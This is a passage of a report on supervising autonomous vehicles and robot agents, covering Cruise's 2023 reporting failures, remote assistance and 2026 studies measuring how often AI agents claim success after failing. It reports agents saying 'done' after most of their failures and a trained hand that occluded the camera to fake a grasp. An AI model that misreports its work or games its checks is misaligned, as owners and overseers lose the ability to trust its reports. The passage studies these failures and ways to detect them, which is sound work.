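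NHTSA requires a description of what happened before, during and after a crash, but Cruise's first two written reports also left out the dragging. Cruise left the first report largely to a paralegal who had not heard about the dragging, and the lawyers who approved the report did not add it. In the second report, due within ten days of the crash, Cruise stated that there was nothing new. It included the dragging only in the third report, in early November, after General Motors had pressed for it.

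### What corrected the account

NHTSA received the full video about three hours after its call and discovered the dragging by watching it. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency, and it did not get its own copy of the video until 13 October. The public found out on 6 October, when *Forbes* quoted a local politician, Aaron Peskin. Cruise had declined to comment for the article.

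The car's own cameras supplied most of the proof, so the problem was more the company's control of the evidence than the evidence itself. (Control of crash records is also at issue in Benavides v. Tesla, covered later.) There was also independent evidence, a bystander's clip on social media that showed where the car had ended up. One Cruise engineer warned colleagues that anyone could work out the dragging by comparing that clip with the car's position in Cruise's video. If a home robot fell on someone in a kitchen, there would be no bystander's clip and, very likely, no trail for a contractor to photograph before the household cleaned up.

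Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead and blames poor leadership, bad coordination and an adversarial attitude to regulators. There is also evidence of intent. Straight after the DMV call, Cruise's deputy general counsel wrote that "no regulator has really clued in that we moved after rolling over the pedestrian." She called this a "bigger concern", which could be read as worry rather than relief, but others recalled a colleague saying that Cruise was lucky not to have been asked. Whatever the motive, staff knew within minutes that the officials had missed the most important fact, and nobody called them back to explain it.

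The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, citing the car's behaviour and the company's silence about it. Cruise then recalled 950 driving systems. California's Public Utilities Commission ordered the company to show why it should not be sanctioned. Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2024 that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had also opened investigations. That month, Cruise acknowledged that the car had mistaken a frontal impact for a side one. State and federal authorities later fined the company, and General Motors eventually gave up the robotaxi business.

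### Remote assistance in 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had more than 3,000 cars in six American cities in February 2026. That month Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to seven companies to ask about the people who help their vehicles remotely. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes his worries about safety, national security and privacy, particularly where the helpers work abroad. At a Senate hearing the day after he wrote, Waymo's chief safety officer confirmed that some of the company's helpers are in the Philippines but, according to The Blaze, could not say how many.

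Waymo (2026) answered publicly two weeks later that about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time, for a fleet that makes over 400,000 trips a week. About half work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half in two cities in the Philippines. These figures work out to an average of less than two minutes of staff time per trip, including time spent waiting for work.

The replies to Markey also let readers compare companies. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, answered on the same day as Waymo, and Tesla, Zoox and May Mobility followed in March.

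| Company | Where remote staff work | The most they can do to a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph (American senior team only) |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Drive it directly at up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
| Zoox | United States | Suggest a path |
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Give information or advice |
| May Mobility | Michigan | Suggest a manoeuvre, or approve one that the vehicle proposes |

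Tesla's staff are therefore remote assistants most of the time and teleoperators occasionally, under one job title. Waymo's 2 mph tool, meant for getting a stranded car off a fast road, is close to teleoperation. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only Waymo's Event Response Team, the American group that also deals with crashes, could move a stopped vehicle. Waymo told Markey that nobody had used the tool outside training.

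In an ordinary request at Waymo, a car that encounters something ambiguous sends a question to a pool of assistants, and software matches it with someone certified for that kind of question. The assistant might check whether the cabin is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car keeps driving itself in the meantime and can reject the advice. In its letter, Waymo says the average wait for an answer is a matter of seconds and that the cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an answer arrives.

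Distance makes little difference to an exchange like that. A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and an American centre, and 250 milliseconds to or from the Philippines. The extra tenth of a second would matter if the assistant were steering, but it doesn't when they spend several seconds looking at a picture. This answers Markey's point about delay, but not his points about security and privacy. For those, Waymo relies on encryption, vetting, and a ban on personal devices where the assistants work.

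When a Waymo car detects a collision, it alerts a remote assistant to confirm it, and is designed to pull over whether or not the assistant does. Waymo does not explain in the letter how the car makes sure nobody is underneath before it moves. It may have a good method, but after the 2023 Cruise collision, regulators ought to ask about this first.

### How many robots one person can supervise

Researchers who study human-robot teams call the number of robots one person can handle the fan-out. A simple formula estimates it:

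robots per person = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with it once, including the time to understand the situation. Suppose each robot runs for 9 minutes alone and then needs 1 minute of help. While one robot runs, the person can spend a minute on each of nine others. One person can therefore handle 10 robots, which is neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one.

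Waymo has about 43 cars for every assistant on duty. If all the cars were driving at once and each request took an assistant 30 seconds, the formula would require a car to drive for 21 minutes between requests. The true figure is lower because some cars are always charging or parked. Waymo treats its actual ratio of assistants to vehicles, and the frequency of requests, as trade secrets.

The formula also relies on requests being spread out over time, but real requests bunch together. If a power cut put out a city's traffic lights and a tenth of a 3,000-car fleet sent requests for help at once, 70 assistants would have 300 requests to answer. A company can respond by adding staff or, as Zoox says it will, by taking cars out of service. If cars can wait safely, the queue is an annoyance rather than a danger, but a stationary car can block a fire engine.

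A more serious assumption is that the robot always detects when it needs help. Neglect time is defined as ending when the robot's work stops being acceptable, but a company that waits for requests can only measure the time until the robot requests help. Suppose the robot in the example still gets into difficulty every 9 minutes but detects this only half the time. Requests now come about every 18 minutes, so the formula allows 19 robots per person instead of 10, even though each robot needs help just as often.

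The Cruise car's software registered a side impact and carried out the response its designers had specified for one. The collision triggered a message to Arizona, but the software's error about where the woman was could not trigger anything, because the software had not detected it. The gripper that closed on air and reported success also failed without detecting it.

### Vigilance, overtrust and the companies' reply

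Having people watch the robots continuously is a poor remedy. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a classic paper on the operators of automated industrial plants, explains why. People cannot keep their attention on a display for long when almost nothing happens, so the more reliable the machine, the less likely its supervisor is to catch the rare failure. Supervisors also lose practice at the work they are supposed to take over. Designers who automate a job because they consider people unreliable still leave people the parts that are too hard to automate.

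People can also trust a robot too much. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide people to a room, then staged a fire alarm with artificial smoke in the corridor. Participants followed the robot towards an unfamiliar exit instead of leaving the way they had come in, even when the same robot had just guided them badly. They were visitors under pressure, not trained staff, so the experiment is better evidence about passengers and households than about remote assistants. But an assistant who approves a vehicle's proposals all day, nearly all of them sensible, could start approving them out of habit.

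The companies reply that they do not rely on remote staff for safety. Waymo told Markey that its assistants do not watch the cars for trouble and that their advice isn't meant to prevent collisions. Aurora requires its trucks to remain safe if no assistant answers, for example by pulling off the motorway. Zoox makes the same argument about stale information, saying its cars should refuse any guidance that conflicts with what their sensors detect.

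This is a good answer to Bainbridge, because no one can fail at constant monitoring if no one is asked to do it. The seven seconds in San Francisco also show how little a remote person could do in an emergency. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over its first 127 million driverless miles. The comparison is the company's own, but it is based on outcomes such as injuries, which are harder to get wrong than a car's record of its own performance.

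The drawback is that the system depends entirely on the car's ability to recognise its own situation. Senator Markey's office (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. Its report on his inquiry, *Remote Backseat Operators*, argues that a vehicle with no driver on board needs far stricter safeguards for remote assistance than one with a human backup. The disagreement is about which failures matter most. Stricter rules for assistants would help with bad advice and slow answers, but not with a car's failure to request help.

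There is little evidence on how often either kind of failure happens. Senator Markey asked each company for every crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Citing commercial confidentiality, Waymo declined to list any in a letter that he might publish. Aurora repeated that its assistants only give advice, but did not say whether there had been any incidents. Markey's office (2026) called the result a "stunning lack of transparency". Waymo can point to one outside check, a 2025 audit in which the certification company TÜV SÜD visited a remote-assistance centre for several days and compared its practice with an industry standard. The audit examined the staff's training, their daily operations and whether they were really only giving advice. To learn about the cars, an auditor would need to take crashes and dangerous stops from police and bystander reports and count how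 often the car had asked for help beforehand.

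## Robot agents that report success after failing

A general-purpose AI model, the kind that writes code and answers questions, can now control a robot arm without any robot-specific training. It decides what the arm should do next and when the job is finished. In a home, the owner would get a phone message based on the model's decision that the job is finished. Three robot studies and one study of software agents, all from 2026, compared claims of completion with what actually happened. In the largest test on a physical arm and its simulated twin, two leading commercial systems claimed completion after most of their failures in simulation.

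### How a general-purpose model drives a robot

The model controls the robot through a program called the harness, which gives it tools for taking a camera image, locating an object, and moving or closing the gripper. The model replies with a tool call, a line of text that names one tool and specifies its inputs. The harness runs the call and returns the result with new images, and the model then chooses its next call. The model and harness together make up an agent.

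Each exchange takes several seconds, so some agents write short programs instead. One program can make five moves in a row, look again after each move, and nudge a block that has slipped.

*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 tasks for agents like these, including the Tower of Hanoi, setting a table, finding a fake coin with a balance, loading toys onto a moving train and folding a T-shirt. In another task, Domino Run, the arm has to stand dominoes in a row so that a swinging pendulum topples them onto a bell. A run ends when the model calls a "done" tool, gives up, or runs out of turns or time. Reaching the goal does not end the run, so the model has to judge from the images whether the dominoes will fall as they should.

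A hidden scoring program, the verifier, determines whether the task succeeded by reading the simulator's record of where every object is. The model never receives the result. Researchers can therefore check every claim that a task is complete against independent evidence, which a household could rarely do.

### Thirteen ways to control the same arm

RUIBench was designed mainly to test how much an agent's performance depends on the commands available to it. Bai's team compared six kinds of command: setting joint angles, shifting the gripper relative to its current position, moving it in small fixed steps, sending it to an absolute position, picking a point in the camera image, and calling a whole skill such as "pick" or "place". The agent issued each kind either one at a time or inside programs, which made 12 interfaces. A thirteenth let the agent choose freely.

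The team tested two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-6 Astra, in 1,950 simulated runs each. The interface strongly affected Claude Code, which succeeded in 45% of runs when it could only take fixed steps one at a time and 81% when it wrote programs of relative movements. Codex's success rate varied less, from 64% to 81%, partly because its programs typically contained a single action. A much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, succeeded in 2% of runs without special training and 27% after training on examples for each interface.

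Both agents also controlled a real arm in 650 episodes covering five of the tasks. A person judged each result and could stop the arm at any time. Claude Code succeeded in 39% of these episodes, compared with 80% in simulation on the same five tasks. Codex succeeded in 57%, compared with 75% in simulation. The physical objects differed from the simulated ones, which may account for part of the drop. But the real arm also had noisier depth readings and slipping grasps, and its two cameras sometimes gave positions for the same object that were 1.5 centimetres apart.

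Programs lost their advantage under these conditions. In one real episode, Claude Code's program placed three dominoes without checking the gaps between them, and the agent then declared the task complete. In successful runs, the agent tended to work more slowly, placing an object, inspecting it and adjusting it.

Bai and colleagues publish rates of false claims only for the simulator, from one test scene per task. Running each of the 30 tasks with each of the 13 interfaces gives 390 runs per agent. Their percentages imply that Claude Code failed 117 times and said it had completed the task after 96 of those failures (82.1%). Codex failed 110 times and said it had completed the task after 78 of them (70.9%).

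### How much a "done" message is worth

Suppose an owner has Claude Code running a robot arm and knows only that it succeeds at about 70% of its jobs. While the owner is out, the app shows "done". How confident should the owner be that the job succeeded?

Claude Code claimed to have completed the task in 94.6% of the simulated runs, and 26.0% of those claims were false. A completion claim therefore raises the owner's confidence that the task was done from 70% to 74%.

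The gain is so small because the agent sends nearly the same message whatever happens. Out of 100 jobs, 70 succeed, and all 70 produce a "done". Of the 30 that fail, about 25 produce one too. The owner receives 95 messages, of which 70 are true. In general:

chance of success after "done" = s × a ÷ (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

Claude Code succeeds 70% of the time and always reports success when it does, but it also reports success after 82.1% of its failures. If it did so after every failure, the message would carry no information, and if it never did, the owner could rely on the message completely. Codex does slightly better, with "done" raising the probability that the task succeeded from 72% to 78%.

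If Claude Code had made claims at the same rates on the real arm as in the simulator, the formula implies that a "done" would have raised the owner's confidence only from 39%, its success rate on that arm, to 44%. This is a rough extrapolation, because the agent may well make claims differently when the images are noisier.

The absence of a success claim was far more informative. Claude Code ended 21 runs without claiming success, and by the same arithmetic all of them had failed, as had all 32 such runs by Codex. An owner who checked Claude Code's work only when it didn't report success would never check a successful run, but would miss 96 of its 117 failures.

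A record of how well the robot does each chore would help an owner more than the robot's message that it has finished. In these runs, neither agent ever folded the T-shirt successfully, so an owner who knew that could disregard any message saying the laundry was done.

### The failure was often in the picture

The agent may have falsely claimed success because the cameras did not show what had gone wrong. To test this, Bai and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the task instruction and the last images the agent had received before it called "done", and asked only whether the task had succeeded. They used a fresh session, without the agent's plan or earlier moves.

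The judge recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's, and accepted nearly all the true ones (95.4% and 98.7%). These figures cover 23 of the 30 tasks, because the team left out the T-shirt task and six others whose outcome is hard to judge from a final image, such as playing a tune on a xylophone. The Codex result is more striking because the agent and the judge were the same model, so having the image was evidently not enough to prevent false claims.

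Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims of success without requesting another look at the scene, and for Codex the figure was 92.1%. Both agents still had recent images, because the harness automatically returned new ones after each movement.

A judge like this could make the owner's message more useful. If its detection rates held for every task and the app showed "done" only when the judge agreed, that message would be right about 90% of the time for Claude Code, up from 74%. The app would also withhold about one true "done" in 20. The 90% figure is probably too high, because the seven tasks left out include those where pictures help least. The next section covers which cameras and other sensors would do better.

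Checks on single actions helped much less. The team added automatic tests that used robot readings and camera measurements to judge whether each grasp and placement had worked. The tests agreed with human labels 97.3% of the time for grasps and 80.0% for placements. One version of the system reported any failed action to the agent, and another also tried to correct the failure.

| Version, 60 runs each | Runs that failed | Failed runs that ended in a completion claim |
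|---|---|---|
| No check | 16 | 14 (87.5%) |
| Failed actions reported | 16 | 13 (81.2%) |
| Failed actions reported and corrected | 20 | 15 (75.0%) |

The number of false claims hardly changed, although the percentages in the last column fall. In the third version, the percentage fell mainly because more runs failed. Only 2 of 32 automatic corrections fixed a failed grasp. Even a perfect check of each grasp would miss many task failures, because an arm can pick up and put down every domino correctly and still leave one gap too wide.

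A similar comparison suggests that better agents may be less likely to warn their owners when they fail. On three of the interfaces, Claude Code failed in 38 of 90 runs when it issued one command at a time, and in 22 of 90 when it wrote programs. False claims of success fell from 27 to 19, but the share of failures that ended in a false claim rose from 71% to 86%.

### A different form for the final report

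Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CodeActionBench*, found much lower rates. Their benchmark has 25 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, including hanging a mug on a rack, opening a microwave and putting bread in a skillet. Agents get colour images but no depth readings or ready-made object detector, so they have to estimate the positions of objects themselves. The researchers tested nine combinations of model and harness, with three attempts per task, and success rates ranged from 2.7% to 73.3%.

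The table compares the three strongest combinations with the two agents in RUIBench. The last column shows the figure an owner would care about, calculated from the published counts and percentages.

| Study | Agent | Runs that succeeded | Failed runs that ended in a success claim | Success claims that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Claude Code, Opus 5.5 | 70.0% | 82.1% | 74.0% |
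| Bai and colleagues | Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 71.8% | 70.9% | 78.2% |
| Lyu and colleagues | Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 73.3% | 15.0% | 94.7% |
| Lyu and colleagues | Researchers' own harness, Opus 5 | 49.3% | 34.2% | 73.5% |
| Lyu and colleagues | Claude Code, Opus 5 | 45.3% | 26.8% | 73.2% |

Codex with GPT-6 Astra succeeded at almost the same rate in both studies, but it claimed success after 71% of its failures in one and 15% in the other. Neither the model nor its overall success rate can explain that difference.

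The form of the final report probably explains some of it. In RUIBench, an agent claims success by calling "done" and has to use a separate tool for giving up to admit failure. In CodeActionBench, the agent makes the same call whether it has finished or is stuck, and has to fill in a field stating whether the task succeeded. An agent that carried out its whole plan but knocked over a domino on the way may not count that as giving up. A yes-or-no field gives it an obvious place to record the failure. Astra correctly reported failure after 14 of its 20 failed attempts.

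Time limits also matter, though mostly for other agents. Across all nine combinations, 345 of 491 failed attempts ended with no claim, mostly because the agent ran out of tool calls or simulated time. Claude Sonnet 5 made only one false success claim in 75 attempts, but it made no claim in 70 of them, so its low rate is not evidence of good judgement. In failed attempts where the agent stated an outcome, the two Opus 5 combinations claimed success about 48% of the time. Counting only such attempts raises Astra's rate slightly, from 15% to 18%.

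The tasks and the scoring also differ. Lyu and colleagues rewrote some instructions to state what counts as success, such as keeping a pot level while the arms lift it. The RUIBench verifier also fails a run for breaking a rule along the way, such as making an illegal move in the Tower of Hanoi, or for a physical anomaly in the simulation, which the agent might have no way of noticing. But most false claims in the subset the judge examined could be recognized as false from the final images, so hidden faults cannot be the main cause there.

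Astra's 15% is 3 attempts out of 20. Even if the attempts are treated as independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%, which is still far below 71%. Running the RUIBench tasks with the CodeActionBench report form would take little effort and would show how much the form itself contributes to the difference.

### Goals reached but never reported

An agent can also fail in the opposite way, by finishing the job without reporting it. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIGIL, an evaluation designed to tell the two failures apart. It places a model in a simulated house with only a first-person camera view and does not tell the model whether its actions worked. The 1,000 test episodes range from clicking on a visible object to finding something in another room and moving it. The model should end each episode with a report such as "success",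 "fail", "on" or "closed".

VIGIL scores models on the share of episodes in which the house ended up in the right state, and on the share in which it did and the model also reported this correctly. Both scores are needed to tell some models apart. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, for example, reached the goal about equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of episodes. When a correct report was also required, Doubao scored 37.1% and InternVL scored 17.4%.

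In 201 of the 399 episodes where InternVL met the goal, it never sent a report. It mostly kept moving around the house until it ran out of steps. In a real home, a robot that kept going after switching on a lamp might switch it off again or knock it over, and its owner would still be waiting for a report.

InternVL ended 661 episodes without a report, and it had reached the goal in about 30% of them. A missing report from this model is therefore much harder to interpret than one from Claude Code or Codex. An owner can't interpret missing reports the same way for every robot, and a software update that replaced the model could change what a missing report means.

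Other models in the test reported too readily. Claude Sonnet 4 sent a false report in 69.9% of all episodes and GPT-5.4 in 54.0%, compared with 24.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These percentages are not comparable with the 82.1% for Claude Code because they are shares of all episodes rather than of failures, and because they include wrong answers about the state of an object, such as reporting that a lamp is off when it is on. The models are also older than the ones in the other two robot studies.

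A missing or wrong report doesn't always mean that the model misread the scene. RoboBrain2.5-4B, a small model trained for robots, scored zero on all the episodes that asked about an object's state, although it had the object in view in 94.4% of them. It failed because it only ever answered "success" or "fail" when the question called for "on", "off", "open" or "closed", so these scores don't show whether it could tell an open fridge from a closed one.

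Chen and colleagues then gave the models two extra signals after each action, one for an object out of reach and one for a blocked path. A real robot could get similar signals from its body sensors. With the signals, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the goal in 13.9 percentage points more episodes and correctly reported success in 13.0 points more. With Claude Sonnet 4, false reports fell by 23 points, but missing reports rose by 8.5 points and correctly reported successes rose by only 0.9. It reported success less often but was not much better at recognising a finished task. As with the checks on grasps and placements, information about single actions did not reliably improve the final judgement.

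### Misjudgement, habit and deception

A model could falsely report success for at least three reasons. It may misjudge the scene or what the task requires. It may say "done" out of habit, because that is how its runs end, whatever the images show. Or it may be trying to deceive the user, which would mean that it had registered the failure and claimed success to make the user believe the task was done.

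The cause of a false success report may not matter to the owner, but an engineer needs to know it to choose a remedy. Better cameras and clearer instructions should reduce misjudgements. A mandatory yes-or-no question, or a judge in a fresh session, might break a habit of reporting success. If the cause were deception, the agent's answers to further questions would also be suspect, and only independent evidence would settle the matter.

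Bai and colleagues print two of Codex's closing messages that seem to show different kinds of misjudgement. In a chess task, Codex wrote that the white knight was on the black king's square, but the judge placed it near the edge of the board, so Codex was wrong about the scene. In Domino Run, Codex correctly reported that "one blue domino fell during handling" but still called "done". It may have misjudged whether the fallen domino mattered, or it may just as easily have been acting out of habit.

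The clearest evidence that agents habitually report success after failing comes from software. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied agents that handle tasks such as flight changes, refunds and online shopping. In one set of tests, AppWorld, agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, so their reports were useless as evidence of the outcome. The cause may lie as much in the program around the model as in the model. The other two designs sometimes reported failure, but they still wrote "success" in 75.8% of the failed runs where they stated an outcome.

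VIGIL has a robot counterpart. Between 65% and 88% of each main model's false success reports came when it was no closer to the target and nothing relevant in the house had changed. A model seems unlikely to judge a task complete after viewing an untouched room, so the models may be ending tasks by default. But Chen and colleagues caution that their test cannot distinguish this from a real misjudgement, and a model that confuses one object with another could also report success too early.

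The fresh judge's results show that GPT-6 Astra could recognise most of Codex's visible failures from the images alone, but not that it had recognised them during the run, when its context also held a long plan and dozens of earlier steps. The judge also had an easier job because it was asked the question directly.

None of the four studies tests for deception. Researchers would need evidence of what the model had registered when it made the claim, and evidence that the claim served some purpose. The domino message is hard to explain as deception, because an agent trying to hide the failure would hardly have mentioned the fallen piece. But that is only one message, and it isn't evidence about the claims that left the failure out.

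Reading a model's written reasoning is not an easy way to check its claim of success. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, had the highest rate of false success in Advani's customer-service tests, reporting success in 79% of its failures. Its reasoning tended to justify the claim instead of checking it. A later section discusses how far such text reflects what drives a model's behaviour.

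Advani also found that AI judges can mistake false successes for real ones. He had five models read transcripts of customer-service runs and rate how likely each was to be a false success. He then measured how often a judge rated a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one; guessing would score 0.5. No judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to give lower suspicion ratings to runs that closed with confident sentences, but none scored above 0.65 with the closing message removed either.

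The judge in RUIBench had good results, but it worked from different evidence. A photograph of a fallen domino shows the outcome, while a transcript mostly shows what the agent tried to do and what it said afterwards. A home robot maker using a second model to check completion claims would do better to give it the final images without the agent's account.

Simple statistical classifiers, trained on word patterns in the transcripts, scored 0.83 on the same measure for tasks that were not in their training data. A company that runs a fleet of robots could use something similar to choose which jobs a person should review. But such a classifier flags messages because they resemble earlier false claims, and it also has no way to check the kitchen itself.

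That study's most encouraging result came from its telecom tests, where false success made up 3% of failures, compared with 45% in the airline tests and 47% in the retail tests. In the telecom tests, the simulated customer could also act on the device and check its state, much as an owner standing next to a robot could look at the shelf. The telecom tasks differed in other ways too, and Advani doesn't claim that the customer's checking caused the lower rate.

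A robot experiment could test that. Researchers could run the same tasks with the same images, telling the agent in some runs that someone will inspect the result, in others that nobody will, and in the rest nothing about inspection. If the false claims are a habit, their number should be about the same in each condition. If the number fell when the agent expected an inspection, the agent might just have looked more carefully, so the researchers would also have to compare runs that ended with equally clear images and in which the agent looked at them equally often. If a difference remained, it would be the first evidence from these tasks that the claims depend on whether the agent expects an inspection.

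## Checking a claimed success with cameras and other sensors

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained to grasp an object. They repeatedly showed a person two video clips of the hand's behaviour and asked which came closer to the goal. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

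This is an old result from a simple simulation, but the evidence was better than most homeowners have, because a human judged the outcome and the robot did not control the camera. The training favoured any movement that looked like a grasp from the camera's position, so the hand could mislead the judge without any intention to deceive. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped people estimate depth. A second camera at the side would probably also have shown the gap between the hand and the object.

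Anyone checking a success that a robot has logged has to choose a sensor that could show that the log is wrong, where to put it, and who or what should interpret its data.

### Joint sensors and a camera compared

The cheapest check uses the sensors already in the robot's joints. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) measured how many false successes those sensors can reveal and how many require a camera to detect.

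The experiment used a simulated two-armed robot with two tasks, transferring a cube and inserting a peg into a socket. Before each run, Bedi shifted and turned the object slightly and varied its friction, so that some attempts failed for physical reasons. Bedi then used a simple rule to decide from the robot's body sensors alone whether to log a success, as a real robot's software might. The true outcome came from the simulator's record of where the object ended up, which was not available to the rule or the later detectors.

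Bedi kept 500 logged successes for each task. Of these, 238 cube transfers (47.6%) and 159 peg insertions (31.8%) had actually failed. These rates depend on how loose the rule was and how far the objects had moved, so they are not estimates of how often real robots log false successes.

Bedi then trained two detectors to find the false ones. One used 39 statistics about the speed of the arm joints during the run. The other used just three numbers from the final camera image: the object's horizontal position, its vertical position and the area it covered. The published percentages imply these counts for the 150 test runs in each task:

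| Task | Detector | False successes caught | True successes wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer | Joint sensors | 69 of 71 (97%) | 2 of 79 |
| Cube transfer | Camera | 70 of 71 (99%) | 1 of 79 |
| Peg insertion | Joint sensors | 31 of 48 (65%) | 19 of 102 |
| Peg insertion | Camera | 45 of 48 (94%) | 1 of 102 |

In the cube task, the camera caught only one more false success than the joint sensors. According to Bedi, this was because the failures changed the load on the arm and therefore how its joints moved. A peg that ends up beside its socket may have little effect on how the joints move.

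Bedi treats the joint-sensor figures as upper bounds, mainly because the simulated sensors had no noise. In the first part of the cube runs, the average speed measure was 0.8598 for true successes and 0.8608 for false ones. The detector could tell them apart only because runs of the same kind were almost identical. On a real robot, ordinary sensor noise would hide a difference that small.

The peg result may also depend on how the arms were controlled. The script that moved them used the peg's exact position to steer towards it, so the arms moved differently when the peg had shifted. The size of the shift also affected whether the insertion succeeded, so the joint movements gave a clue to the outcome. A robot without the peg's exact position might not provide that clue.

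The camera figures are probably also optimistic, because the detector picked out the object by its colour in a computer-generated image and was tested on the same task it was trained on. Both sets of results come from a single random seed. Even so, the study is good evidence that a robot's body sensors can miss a failure that is obvious in a picture. Adding force readings made no measurable difference in these two tasks, but it might help in others.

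### What cameras and their judges miss

A home robot does many different chores, so its maker can't easily train a separate detector for each. The usual alternative is a general vision-language model, which takes the instruction and a recording and decides whether the task succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources, 12 of which used real robots.

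Each judge's score was its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures it recognised. Guessing scores 0.5. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77, and none scored above 0.60 on assembly work that depended on close contact between parts.

Bedi's camera detector would score 0.96 on the same scale for inserting a peg. But it was trained on one task in a clean simulation, whereas the FailBench judges had to interpret unfamiliar objects in real recordings. In a picture of the whole workspace, only a few dozen pixels may show whether a peg is fully seated. The judges did much better when the outcome depended on which object had moved. Cropping the picture to the decisive area raised Gemini's average from 0.773 to 0.797 but did not solve the assembly cases.

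Results from a maker's own laboratory may also exaggerate how well a judge would do in somebody's kitchen. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports that a specially trained judge reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on new attempts by the model of robot it was trained on. The chance that the judge ranked a random success above a random failure fell from 0.993 on that robot to 0.890 on robots and laboratories absent from its training. The general model it was built from scored 0.900 on those, so the special training brought no advantage there.

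When a picture was ambiguous, the judges tended to choose success. In one FailBench example, a gripper that never closed seemed to be holding grapes in one camera's view, but two other cameras showed them still on the table. The judge had all three views and still answered "success". An extra viewpoint helps only if the judge compares it with the others and resolves any conflict correctly.

Robots can make a similar mistake during the task. In an example from *World Action Agent* (2026), an agent judged that its fingers were on either side of a pudding box, although the side view showed the box out of line with them. It closed the gripper on nothing and noticed the miss only in the next image. *ReViP* (2026) describes a related fault in π0, a vision-language-action model that, on long tasks, often followed its internal state rather than what the cameras showed.

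Newer models may be better judges. In a fresh session, GPT-6 Astra recognised most of the false claims it examined in RUIBench. But a better model can't recover a detail that the camera didn't record. Four of FailBench's sources also recorded force or sound, which the judges did not use. The sound of a latch clicking, for example, might be better evidence that a door is closed than another look at the door.

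### A separate evaluator on three robots

*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Thea, a robot control system in which a language model chooses the next action and a separate visual evaluator checks whether the action worked. The software runs the evaluator after every manipulation, and the language model can't skip this check.

The evaluator receives the current camera images and a short description of what the world should look like if the action succeeded. It does not receive the language model's reasoning or any claim that the action worked. It returns "success", "failure" or "in progress", and gives a reason for any failure, for example that the robot stopped too far from the bottle to grasp it.

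Wang's team tested the evaluator on 90 moments from recordings of three robots, the Astribot S1, AgileX Cobot Magic and Unitree G1. Thirty moments followed a success, thirty followed a failure, and thirty came from the middle of an action. Two people had labelled each moment after watching the full recording. The evaluator agreed with them 93.3% of the time. It made six errors, accepting two failures and four unfinished actions as successes.

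The benefit of such a check grows with the length of a task. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of success and the robot never checks its work, the chance of completing all five is 0.8⁵, or 0.33. Wang and colleagues calculate what happens if the robot can make up to five attempts at each step, and the evaluator is right 93% of the time. It triggers a retry when it detects a failure or wrongly rejects a success:

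chance of a retry = 0.8 × 0.07 + 0.2 × 0.93 = 0.242

A step ends in true success if an attempt works and the evaluator accepts it, either at once or after one or more retries:

chance that a step succeeds = 0.8 × 0.93 × (1 − 0.242⁵) ÷ (1 − 0.242) ≈ 0.98

Over five steps, this gives a success rate of about 0.91, which is calculated rather than measured. In trials on the Astribot, Thea succeeded more often than the alternatives at all three levels of difficulty. But those systems differed from it in other ways too, so the trials do not show how much the evaluator contributed.

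The formula assumes that the evaluator is equally likely to misjudge a success and a failure. With the error rates the team observed for each, the result is slightly better, about 0.92. Nearly all of the remaining 8% of tasks would end with the robot falsely reporting success, because it would almost never use up its five attempts. The owner would get far fewer false messages than without the evaluator, but no warning about the failures that remained.

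The evaluator's rate of accepting failures is also uncertain, since it comes from 2 cases out of 30. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 22%, which would reduce the five-step success rate to about 0.77. Retries may not be independent either. Wang and colleagues argue that later retries should be more likely to succeed because the evaluator explains what went wrong. In the pudding-box run, however, repeated attempts at the grasp used up the whole episode.

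### Errors in benchmarks' own checkers

The hand-written success checkers that score simulated tasks have perfect information about the scene, but their programmers may still have chosen the wrong tests. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited the checkers for 142 tasks in the RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo benchmarks.

A language model compared each task's instruction with the checker's code and proposed situations the checker might misjudge. It then built those situations in the simulator and ran the original checker on them. A second model reviewed images of the results without seeing the code, so the checker's logic could not influence its judgement. The team found 61 defects in 49 tasks, and two human annotators confirmed them all.

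Forty of the defects made a checker accept an unfinished or incorrect result. One checker counted a bottle as shaken when the robot had only lifted it. Another counted a straw lying across the rim of a cup as inside it. The other 21 defects made checkers reject correct work, such as a figure 8 that the robot had rotated 180 degrees, even though an 8 looks the same either way up.

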